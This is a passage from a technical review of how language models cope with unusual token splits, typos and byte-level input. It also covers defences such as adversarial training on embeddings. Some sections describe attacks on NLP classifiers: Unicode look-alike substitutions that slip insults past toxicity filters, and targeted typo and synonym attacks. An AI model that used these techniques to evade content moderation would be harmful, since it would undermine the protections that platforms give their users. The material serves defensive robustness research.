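To measure the drawbacks of splitting words during pre-training, the researchers trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch with one cut for every two tokens. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 29.77 to 53.06 on ordinary text. This is unsurprising, because the model had learned to assign probability to split words as well as whole ones. On randomly split text, perplexity fell from 474.72 to 30.28. Accuracy on ordinary school science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%.

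Making fewer cuts may harm performance less. Sims and colleagues used one cut per ten tokens and found no loss on standard language tests. Fine-tuning can also avoid some of the harm by splitting only the questions, so that the model still learns to write answers in standard tokens. The Llama model's accuracy on letter questions did not fall, but those results don't show how the same fine-tuning would affect its other abilities.

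### How large models manage without it

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on words split in unfamiliar ways. The models had received no special training for this. Averaged over 20 tests, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal score with random splits and 90.8% when every letter was a separate token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

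These averages make weak results look better than they are, because many of the tests are multiple choice. On difficult science questions with four choices, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single letters. That is 42% of its original score, but guessing would get 25% of the questions right, which is about a third of the original score. Unfamiliar splits can also improve accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of large numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy in addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

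Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied how this tolerance develops. A model with perfect symmetry would respond identically to every split of the same text. The researchers gave OLMo-2-7B a randomly split passage, followed by the same passage in standard tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy by averaging $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The average fell from about 2.5 without the first copy to about 0.06 with it, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 8% to 94%. The model could evidently match the random pieces to the standard tokens, and it got better at this during pre-training.

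The symmetry is only partial, since random splits still made the model fail more often on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions sharply reduced failures with both standard and random splits. Among the other models, Qwen3-8B had the smallest gap between the two kinds of split, while Gemma and Pythia models had much larger gaps.

### Rebuilding the word inside the network

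Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the mechanism behind this tolerance. They gave three models questions one letter at a time. At each layer, they compared the vector at every letter's position with the rows of the embedding table and listed the five best-matching tokens. If $T$ is the set of tokens in the standard split and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all tokens listed at layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

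$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}.$$

The table shows results for easy science questions, with the highest recovery score from any layer:

| Model | Standard tokens | Single letters | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

All three models rebuilt many of the original tokens, although they had received only letters. But finding a word in the vectors doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues tried removing it. Each token $t$ has an output vector $w_t$, which the model uses to score that token as a possible next one. At the positions of the word's letters, they changed each internal vector $h$ to

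$$h - \langle h, w_t \rangle w_t.$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this removes only the part of $h$ that points in the token's direction. They did this from a chosen layer to the end of the network and repeated the test with different starting layers.

Accuracy fell substantially when removal began in the early layers but hardly fell when it began in the late layers. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy. This is good evidence that the models use the rebuilt words early on and need them less afterwards. However, starting earlier also means changing more layers, which could reduce accuracy more whichever direction is removed. Removing an unrelated direction from the same layers would help rule this out.

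A second experiment blocked attention between letters of the same word, which lowered both recovery and accuracy when done in the early layers. When Yang and colleagues spelled out "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter, the model gave *Paris* a probability of 99.98%. Blocking attention among the letters of *France* cut this to 18%, with *Rome* at 17% and *Berlin* at 12%. The model still answered with a capital city but had mostly lost the information about which country the question named.

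Recovery alone doesn't explain why some models are more robust than others. Qwen had the lowest recovery score but lost the least accuracy. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words in their early layers and were more robust, but Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families.

### When the letters change too

Yang and colleagues used correctly spelled text, so their experiments support only the claim about new splits. A network that assembles words from letters might well cope with one wrong letter, but they did not test this. The Llama tests of random and chosen splits also changed no letters.

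The April 2026 study included one test with misspellings, which gave its 50-million-parameter model TokSuite's altered questions, split in the standard way. Pre-training on random splits raised accuracy on keyboard typos from 29.3% to 41.5%, but lowered it on contractions from 58.5% to 41.5% and overall from 37.5% to 36.2%. The typo scores match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so the gain may be partly chance. Provilkov and colleagues' translation test is much stronger evidence that training on varied splits helps with typos, but nobody has shown the same benefit in a large language model.

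Models seem to handle unfamiliar splits and misspellings in related ways. When Zheng and colleagues split correctly spelled questions into letters, models without instruction tuning responded with misspelled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". They suggest that these models take the odd tokens for spelling mistakes and imitate them, while instruction-tuned models understand the question without copying its style. Jain and colleagues found that the effects of typos and new splits on OLMo's internal vectors developed similarly during pre-training. The average displacement settled in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew.

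However, OLMo failed less often on HumanEval when the problem descriptions contained typos than when the prompts had random splits. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos lead the model to try a wider range of solutions. But the typos may just have been milder, since they did not change the surrounding code and lengthened the prompt less.

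## Models that read characters or bytes

Training on random splits prepares a subword model for words that are split in unfamiliar ways. A more drastic approach is to drop subwords and give the model characters or bytes. No word is then out of vocabulary, and a typo changes only the mistyped part of the input.

Models that read characters or bytes have to process longer sequences. *Misspelling* is three tokens for BERT but eleven bytes for a byte-level model. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Bolmo* that byte sequences are on average at least four times as long as token sequences. A transformer runs its layers on every item in the sequence, so computation grows at least as fast as length. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, compared 24-layer models trained on the same four billion words. The subword model trained 3.2 times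 as fast as the byte-level one, ran 3.6 times as fast, and needed about half as much memory in training. Minixhofer and colleagues report that all leading large language models still used subwords in December 2025.

### CharacterBERT and ByT5

Early designs either avoided the extra length or accepted it. In 2020, El Boukkouri and colleagues avoided it with CharacterBERT, which replaced BERT's WordPiece tokenizer with one vector per word, computed from the word's letters much as in the translation system charCNN. The transformer's input therefore got no longer. On medical text with added misspellings, CharacterBERT was more accurate than a BERT with the same medical training. This design suits a model that labels text, but a model that writes text also needs a way to produce words letter by letter.

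ByT5 (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2022), from Google, takes bytes as input and produces bytes as output. It is otherwise close to an ordinary transformer and processes the longer sequences that bytes produce. The paper lists robustness to noise, the ability to process any language and the removal of error-prone preprocessing among the benefits of byte-level models.

### Patches instead of tokens

Many bytes are easy to predict, such as the *e* after *Shakespear*, and running a large network for each one wastes computation. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLT, a model from Meta that groups bytes into patches of varying length and runs its large network once per patch. BLT starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict.

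To find these places, they first train a small language model, with 100 million parameters, to predict bytes. Let $p(v \mid x_{<i})$ be the probability it gives to byte value $v$ at position $i$, based on all earlier bytes. The entropy at that position is

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

The entropy is zero when the small model gives one byte all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more bytes. If 20 letters are equally likely after a space, the entropy is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If *e* has a probability of 99% after *Shakespear* and one other byte has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. With a threshold of 1, BLT would start a new patch after the space but not after *Shakespear*. Pagnoni and colleagues also tried a rule that starts a patch wherever the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next.

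BLT then processes the text in three stages. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, the large transformer uses the patch vectors to predict the next patch, and a small decoder turns this prediction back into bytes. There is no fixed list of patches, so any string can form one. To help the encoder recognise common strings, BLT adds to each byte's vector the vectors for the n-grams of three to eight bytes that end at that byte. As in fastText, a hash function assigns these n-grams to a limited number of slots.

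Pagnoni and colleagues compared BLT with the Llama 3 architecture, giving each model 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training computation. BLT averaged 61.1% over seven standard tests, and Llama averaged 60.0%. This version of BLT used patches averaging 4.5 bytes, about the same as Llama's tokens at 4.4, so it saved little or no computation. Another version, which started patches at spaces and averaged 6.1 bytes per patch, scored 58.0%. In a separate study of how the models improve with size, BLT with 8-byte patches performed between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and these patches would cut the computation needed to run the model by nearly half.

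Pagnoni and colleagues also report that BLT is more robust to noisy input than models with a tokenizer, though typos still affect it. After a typo, the small model no longer has a familiar word to continue, so the next letter is hard to predict and BLT probably starts extra patches there. One wrong letter also changes many of the added vectors, since it belongs to 33 n-grams (three 3-grams, four 4-grams and so on up to eight 8-grams). BLT's advantage is that the encoder still receives the correct bytes on either side of the error.

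Other models learn where to put the boundaries as part of their main training. *From Tokens to Bytes I*, an October 2026 report from the AI company Cartesia, describes a byte-level model of this kind that used a tenth of the computation and data of a comparable open model with 3 billion parameters and outperformed it. The length of byte sequences is therefore becoming a weaker argument against byte-level models.

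### Converting a subword model

Most byte-level models are trained from scratch, which puts them at a disadvantage because developers of subword models keep improving their data and training methods. Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted existing subword models. They made Bolmo 7B from Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and Bolmo 1B from the older OLMo 2 1B. Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) gives several reasons for abandoning subwords, including poor understanding of characters, awkward behaviour with rare words and a vocabulary that works poorly for some languages. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from LMU Munich, one researcher's university.

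Bolmo has the same three parts as BLT, with Olmo 3's transformer in the middle. That transformer has only received Olmo's tokens, so Bolmo's patches need to match them closely. This is hard because a subword tokenizer uses later letters to decide where a token ends. In *Hello Wor!*, it ends a token after the *r*, but in *Hello World!* it does not. Both texts are identical up to the *r*, so a program that uses only the bytes up to there cannot get both right.

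Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead. If $\hat{e}_t$ is the encoder's vector for byte $t$, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, the score for a boundary after that byte is

$$b_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\big(W_q \hat{e}_{t+1},\, W_k \hat{e}_t\big)\Big).$$

The score is 0 when the two transformed vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Bolmo ends the patch if the score exceeds a threshold. During generation, the next byte does not exist yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with whether the patch ends after it. This doubles the number of possible outputs from 256 to 512.

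In a test with the smaller model, the extra byte raised agreement with the tokenizer's boundary decisions from 96.0% to 99.2% and the average score over nine benchmarks from 42.5% to 55.6%. The original model averaged 59.3%. The transformer in this test still had its original weights, so the result shows how badly a few misplaced boundaries can affect a network trained with a particular tokenizer.

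### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Minixhofer and colleagues keep Olmo's transformer fixed and train only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens of text. The boundary predictor learns to copy the tokenizer. The encoder learns to produce patch vectors that have the same effect as Olmo's old token embeddings. Mimick and LOVE compared their new vectors with existing ones directly, but Bolmo makes the comparison after both have passed through the first four layers of the transformer:

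$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} = \lVert M_4(h) - M_4(e) \rVert.$$

Here $h$ stands for the new patch vectors, $e$ for the old embeddings, and $M_4$ for those four layers. Two vectors can be close and still lead to different results later in the network. Comparing them after four layers worked substantially better than comparing them directly.

The decoder learns to give each patch the probability that Olmo gives the matching token. For example, if Olmo gives the token *cat* a probability of 36%, Bolmo's probabilities for its three bytes should multiply to 36%. They could be 0.5 for *c*, 0.8 for *a* after *c*, and 0.9 for *t* and the end of the patch after *ca*. The decoder also learns to predict the actual next byte.

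The second stage trains the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, or about 173 billion bytes, so that the transformer can learn to use the new information about letters. Minixhofer and colleagues put this at less than 1% of a typical budget for training a model from scratch. That figure excludes the first stage, which takes less compute per token because most of the transformer needs no backward pass. It also excludes the original training of Olmo 3, the model being converted.

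Developers can also reuse later training of the original model. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the transformer weights of the base Olmo 3 from those of a version trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to Bolmo's weights. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. The method does not work for every model.

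### What Bolmo gained and lost

The training text for Bolmo included about 75 million tokens of spelling exercises, in which a model must spell out a word, reverse it, or swap, delete or replace some of its letters. To separate the effect of this text from the effect of using bytes, Minixhofer and colleagues also gave Olmo 3 the second stage's amount of training on the same data, with its tokenizer unchanged. The table gives average scores for each group of tests:

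| Tests | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with the extra training | Bolmo | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character understanding | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 | 49.3 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Other questions and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 68.4 |

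Bolmo scores 19.1 points higher than the original Olmo on character understanding. Olmo gained 15.0 points from the extra training alone, so using bytes accounts for the remaining 4.1. The spelling exercises made up only 0.04% of the training text and were all in English, yet scores also rose on a test that covers other languages. Minixhofer and colleagues found that without such exercises, byte-level models did not learn to manipulate letters in so short a training run. BLT, which also works from bytes, scored below the original Olmo, possibly because it trained on less text. Its score still shows that access to letters does not by itself make a model good at spelling.

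The extra training also explains most of Bolmo's loss in mathematics. Bolmo scored 6.4 points below the original Olmo, but the extra training alone lowered Olmo's score by 5.5 points, with no change of tokenizer. Bolmo's small lead in programming comes from tests that allow 16 attempts. On HumanEval, Bolmo solved 74.7% of problems within 16 attempts and Olmo solved 71.1%, but on the first attempt Bolmo solved only 40.6% and Olmo solved 49.0%.

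Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second and Olmo about 150. Bolmo becomes faster than Olmo when its patches average more than about 6.6 bytes. Patches can be this long because they don't have to come from a fixed vocabulary, but Bolmo's scores fall gradually as patches get longer.

### Spelling a word and reading a misspelled one

None of the tests in the December 2025 paper uses misspelled text. In the character tests, a model edits a correctly spelled word, which is a different skill from answering a question that contains typos. In the comparison with Olmo, extra training raised Olmo's spelling score by 15 points but did not change how its tokenizer splits *mispselling*. A higher spelling score is therefore poor evidence that a model will cope with noisy text.

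Bolmo's design may also leave it sensitive to typos. Its boundary predictor imitates a subword tokenizer, so a typo probably changes its patches much as it would change Olmo's tokens. Bolmo also keeps Olmo's embedding table. At each byte, it adds the vector of the longest subword in Olmo's vocabulary that ends there, and a typo can change which subword that is. Bolmo also receives the individual bytes and may have learned to rely on them when a word looks wrong, but someone would need to test it on misspelled questions to find out.

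Edman and Fraser argue that patches also limit a model's ability to spell. They trained models of several designs on ordinary text, then on a mixture in which 1% of the text was spelling exercises. Afterwards, a model that used bytes in every layer got 55.8% of the exercises right, and a subword model got 33.1%. The design most like Bolmo and BLT, in which 18 of 24 layers work on whole words, got only 17.8%. It reached 92.0% when the later training consisted entirely of spelling exercises, so it could learn the task but learned it poorly when the exercises were a small share of the text. A design that alternated between byte and word layers scored 44.3% on the mixture and trained twice as fast as the all-byte model. These tests, too, use correctly spelled words.

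The evidence for accuracy on noisy text comes from other models, namely ByT5, BLT and the character-level model that Tao and colleagues tested. None of this shows that reading bytes protects a model against an attacker. The attacks on film-review classifiers showed that an attacker can create more distinct inputs for a model that receives every letter.

### Letters that only look alike

Bytes identify a character but don't describe its shape. The Latin *a* and the Cyrillic *а* look the same in most fonts, but UTF-8 stores the first as the single byte 97 and the second as the bytes 208 and 176. If someone replaces the Latin letter in *bank* with the Cyrillic one, a byte-level model receives two bytes that have no connection with the one they replace. It can learn that the two letters are interchangeable only if its training text contains enough such swaps.

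People already use substitutions of this kind to get insults past filters and to imitate the addresses of well-known websites. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured how much they confuse people and language systems. Their program, VIPER, goes through a text and replaces each character with a similar one with probability $p$. They drew the replacements from three lists:

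- The image list comes from drawing each of 30,000 Unicode characters on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels. The 576 brightness values form a vector, and characters with similar vectors count as look-alikes. This sometimes produces a different letter, such as *b* for *h*.
- The description list uses Unicode's official names. "Latin small letter a with grave" can replace "Latin small letter a" because both names refer to the same letter.
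- The easy list has one replacement for each letter, which is the same letter with an accent or other mark above or below it.

Six people with native or near-native English tried to restore the original sentences. Even when VIPER had replaced 80% of the characters, they got at least 93% of characters right on average, whichever list VIPER used. With the easy list, they restored 75% of sentences perfectly, slightly more than the 72.5% of unaltered sentences they copied perfectly. Their copying mistakes were mostly misspellings or the wrong kind of quotation mark.

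The language systems did far worse, with scores falling by up to 82%. All three part-of-speech labelling programs scored below 60% of their normal level when VIPER replaced 40% of the characters. A system that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its score when VIPER replaced only 10%. Toxic comment detection seemed sturdier, losing 30% only when VIPER replaced 90% of characters, but guessing gets about half marks on that task's measure, so the score had less room to fall. The easy list, which hardly affected people, lowered the systems' scores almost exactly as much as the description list.

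Several of these systems worked from characters. Eger and colleagues used a version of ELMo, an earlier language model that computes each word's vector from its letters, and gave it an entry for each of the 30,000 characters, so no word or character was out of vocabulary. However, most of the unusual characters rarely occur in English text, so their vectors stayed close to random. For example, the nearest neighbours of the vector for *i* were nearly all Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. The token *SolidGoldMagikarp* had the same problem, since it was in the vocabulary but received almost no training.

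### Three protections against look-alikes

Eger and colleagues tried to give the model the information about character shapes that it lacked. They replaced ELMo's learned character vectors with the 576 brightness values from the image list and kept these fixed in training. An *à* then starts out with nearly the same vector as an *a*, even if the model has never seen an *à*. These visual character embeddings helped a lot with pronunciation, which depends on every letter. When used alone, they slightly lowered the scores for tagging parts of speech and grouping words into phrases, perhaps because ELMo's later layers weakened their effect.

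Eger and colleagues also trained systems on text in which VIPER had replaced 20% of the characters, to protect them against such changes. They call this adversarial training, but VIPER picks its replacements at random, so it is closer to the noise training that Belinkov and Bisk used. When VIPER replaced half the characters in the test text, this training recovered 17% of the normal score for phrases and 12% for parts of speech. It did not help with pronunciation when the test used the description list, whose replacements had not appeared in training.

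Visual embeddings and training on altered text worked much better together. In part-of-speech tagging, the combination recovered about 20% of the normal score, although visual embeddings alone had slightly hurt performance. Training on altered text apparently taught the system to use the embeddings' information about character shape. Training with random characters instead of look-alikes also helped, but less.

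The simplest defense was a rule that replaces every unusual character with the plain English letter or punctuation mark it most resembles before the system processes the text. This restored nearly all of the lost performance on the easy list but slightly hurt performance on clean text, which contains a few foreign characters. On the more varied description list, the combined method worked better than this rule for every task except toxic comments. No defense was sufficient against heavy changes. When VIPER replaced 90% of the characters, the phrase system scored below 60% of its normal score even with the combined method. Comparing pixels doesn't account for changes of size, so a small raised *s* counts as very different from an ordinary one.

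VIPER chooses which characters to replace at random, so these results understate what an attacker could do by targeting insults. With 10% of characters replaced, the toxicity rating fell for 24.1% of toxic comments. In 55% of these cases, VIPER had altered a word from a list of 20 offensive terms. Changing the insult in one comment lowered its rating from 3.29 to 0.11 on a scale up to 6, while changing *he* in another comment hardly affected that comment's rating.

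The conversion rule could undo many such changes in an English comment section. But on a site that also has Russian users, it would turn every genuine Cyrillic word into a string of Latin letters. Eger and colleagues tested the rule only on English.

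## Training classifiers on perturbed embeddings

The methods so far deal with changes to the text, such as a typo, a differently split word or a look-alike letter. Researchers have also trained models for robustness by perturbing the embeddings instead of the text. However, a model that is robust to perturbed embeddings may still fail when someone changes a word.

### One step in the worst direction

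Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow brought this kind of training to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Let $s$ be all the word vectors of a review joined into one long vector, and let $p(y \mid s)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the right label $y$. They compute the gradient $g$, which shows how this probability responds to each number in $s$, and move $s$ by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the opposite direction:

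$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s).$$

The classifier then trains on both versions of the review, by minimising

$$-\log p(y \mid s) - \log p(y \mid s + \delta).$$

Because the worst direction depends on the classifier's current weights, the program recomputes $\delta$ at every training step.

Suppose a text has a single vector with two numbers, $s = (1, 2)$, and the gradient there is $g = (-0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the movement is $\delta = (0.06, -0.08)$ and the new vector is $(1.06, 1.92)$. The logarithm of the probability falls by about $0.3 \times 0.06 + 0.4 \times 0.08 = 0.05$, so a probability of 80% drops to about 76%. A movement of the same length at right angles to the gradient, $(0.08, 0.06)$, would leave the probability almost unchanged.

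Training could make such movements harmless simply by lengthening all the embeddings, since a fixed distance matters less to a longer vector. To rule this out, Miyato and colleagues normalise the vector $v_k$ of each word:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

The normalisation uses the mean and variance over the whole vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs. In the film review experiment the vectors have 256 numbers, so a typical normalised vector has a length of about $\sqrt{256} = 16$. A perturbation radius of 5 for the whole review worked well. If the perturbation is spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, each vector moves by $5/\sqrt{239} \approx 0.32$, or about 2% of its length.

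They compared this training with random movements on IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled examples for training:

| Movement of the embeddings in training | Reviews misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.39% |
| Random, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Worst direction, labelled reviews | 6.21% |
| Worst direction, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

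The last row uses virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels because it only trains the classifier to keep the prediction it made before the embeddings were perturbed.

Random movement helps less because it hardly ever points in a harmful direction. An average review has $239 \times 256 = 61{,}184$ numbers, and a random direction in a space that large is almost at right angles to the gradient. Typically, only about 1/247 of a random movement's length lies along the gradient, so it changes the probability by roughly 0.4% as much as the worst movement does.

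Adversarial training also changed which words had similar vectors. *Good* and *bad* occur in similar sentences, and in the ordinary classifier *bad* was the third-nearest neighbour of *good*. After adversarial training it was the 19th, so a small perturbation to the vector for *good* was less likely to bring it close to the vector for *bad*.

Miyato and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They state that they did not intend the method as a defence, because an attacker presumably can't access the embeddings and a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word. The method did not always improve accuracy. On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short review snippets with fewer than 10,000 labelled training examples, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training raised it to 19.1%.

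### Several smaller steps

The gradient is only accurate near the point where it was computed, so one long step may miss the worst place in the ball. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, took several shorter steps instead, a method called projected gradient ascent. Let $X$ be the table of a text's embeddings, with one row per token, and let $g(\delta_t)$ now be the gradient of the training loss at $X + \delta_t$, so that following it does harm. Each step has length $\alpha$:

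$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert \delta \rVert_F \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert_F}\right).$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Euclidean length of the table's entries taken as one long vector. The projection $\Pi$ shortens $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ whenever a step takes it outside the ball.

In the two-number example, starting from zero with steps of 0.08, the first step gives $\delta = (0.048, -0.064)$. If the steepest direction at the new point is $(1, 0)$, the second step gives $\delta = (0.128, -0.064)$. Its length, 0.143, exceeds the radius of 0.1, so the projection shortens it to $(0.089, -0.045)$.

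Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and ordinary projected training uses them only to find the final $\delta$. The backward pass can also produce the gradients for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB collects these gradients at every step and updates the weights with their average, so the model also learns from the intermediate values of $\delta$. Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps per update, starting from a random $\delta$.

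FreeLB raised BERT's average score on the GLUE tests from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 93.5% to 93.6% on film reviews. Its scores on paraphrases of news sentences fell slightly. Researchers have since applied similar training to large language models.

Zhu and colleagues also measured robustness inside the embedding space. They took examples that every version of RoBERTa classified correctly and used 2,000 steps to search for the largest rise in loss near each one. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On a test of grammatical judgement, it was 0.00061 after ordinary training, 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.0128 after adversarial training with projected gradient descent. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore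 does not always make a model more robust to them.

### How far apart are the words?

Zhu and colleagues describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no text would produce. This suggests that resisting it also protects a model against changed words, since a model that answers correctly everywhere in the ball will answer correctly for any changed word whose vector lies there. The argument fails if the ball doesn't contain the vectors of the words an attacker would use.

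In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. They used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest difference in any single coordinate, so $(0.10, 0.50)$ and $(0.13, 0.48)$ are 0.03 apart. The two closest tokens were 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106.

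Zhang and colleagues certify BERT-tiny at radii of 0.001 and 0.002. Even the two closest token vectors are 15 times the larger radius apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 53 times that radius. A guarantee within this radius therefore covers no word changes, and Zhang and colleagues say that it concerns gradual changes to vectors instead. A radius of 0.106 would include at least one other token for about half the tokens, but the nearest token might not be a synonym or the result of a typo.

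These distances can't be compared directly with FreeLB's radii. BERT-tiny's vectors have 128 numbers, so two tokens that are 0.106 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm may be anywhere from 0.106 to $0.106 \times \sqrt{128} = 1.2$ apart in Euclidean distance. FreeLB's radius also limits the combined movement of all the tokens in a text.

A typo can also change the number of subword tokens. The typo in *misspelling* replaced three tokens with four, so the embedding matrix gained a row. In FreeLB, $\delta$ always has the same number of rows as $X$, so it cannot represent this change, however large the radius.

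A typo can move a word's vector a long way even when the number of vectors stays the same. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) examined a news classifier that computes each word's vector from its letters. Changing one letter turned *local* into *loral*, whose nearest words were *moral* and *coral*, and *local* was not among the five nearest.

### Typos chosen by an attacker

HotFlip attacks this classifier with the gradient estimate described earlier for the translation system, and it may change up to 10% of a text's characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared several kinds of training against attacks that replace letters:

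| Training | Error on unaltered text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Moved character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Letter changes chosen to do harm | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on perturbed embeddings gave some protection, more than training on random typos did. Training on harmful typos worked much better, though the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The test favours perturbed embeddings, because replacing a letter in this model never changes the number of character vectors. The method may protect BERT less, since a typo there often changes the number of tokens.

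### Synonyms chosen by an attacker

Most later tests replace whole words with similar ones. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared eleven existing defences for BERT under the same attacks. They found that FreeLB did better without its limit on $\varepsilon$ and with many more steps, and named this version FreeLB++. It takes 30 steps for news articles and 10 for film reviews.

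The attacker may replace up to 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review, and has a limited number of queries. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered text, then under the attacks TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack:

| Training | News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 / 19.1 / 23.5 / 27.2 | 92.1 / 10.3 / 5.3 / 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 / 38.6 / 43.3 / 42.9 | 91.9 / 19.0 / 16.1 / 7.4 |
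| FreeLB | 94.7 / 31.6 / 32.9 / 43.9 | 93.0 / 29.4 / 22.9 / 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 51.5 / 55.9 / 41.8 | 93.2 / 45.3 / 42.9 / 39.9 |

This is the best evidence that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against changed words. FreeLB++ more than doubled accuracy under two of the attacks on news and raised it at least fourfold on film reviews, while slightly improving accuracy on unaltered text. However, it did no better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack on news. The figures also measure only accuracy under attacks that were allowed a limited number of queries.

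When Li and colleagues increased the radius used to train FreeLB, its score against TextFooler on news rose from 30.5% at a radius of 0.01 to 36.1% at 0.1 and 45.8% at 1. They describe 0.01 as the usual setting, but Zhu and colleagues had used 0.15 to 0.6 for eight of the GLUE tasks, so the comparison may understate what the original FreeLB can do. A radius of 1 gave the same scores as no limit, because the fixed number of short steps never moved the vectors that far.

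A rough calculation suggests that this protection does not come from training on a region that contains the attacker's replacements. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) reports that words in BERT's embedding table are on average 1.48 apart in Euclidean distance. News articles in the benchmark average 44 words, of which the attacker may replace 13. If each replacement moved a vector by 1.48, the article's whole table of vectors would move by $1.48 \times \sqrt{13} = 5.3$, far outside a radius of 1. Synonyms are probably closer together than average words, but 13 equally distant ones would fit inside the ball only if each lay within 0.28 of the word it replaced. Training inside the ball seems to have made the model less sensitive to changes outside it too, but does not guarantee robustness there.

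Accuracy on unaltered text peaked at 5 steps, and FreeLB++'s accuracy under attack peaked at 30. Both fell with more steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors eventually move so far that they no longer resemble the original text.

### Matching attacked texts to the originals

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) moved the vectors of a news item about Tiger Woods through about 30 very large steps, then replaced each vector with the nearest token to see what the text had become. "Already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". The vectors had moved far enough to reach other words, but an attacker could not have used those words without changing the meaning.

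They therefore train on real word replacements, but not by simply adding attacked texts to the training set. SemRoDe first runs an attack on 10% of the training texts. BERT turns each text into a single vector before choosing a label, and SemRoDe adds a penalty when these vectors differ between the original texts and the attacked ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}(H_{\text{original}}, H_{\text{attacked}}).$$

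$H$ is a set of text vectors, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two sets are by comparing averages. At this stage each text has one vector, regardless of how many tokens it contains, so the method could also handle changes that add or remove tokens.

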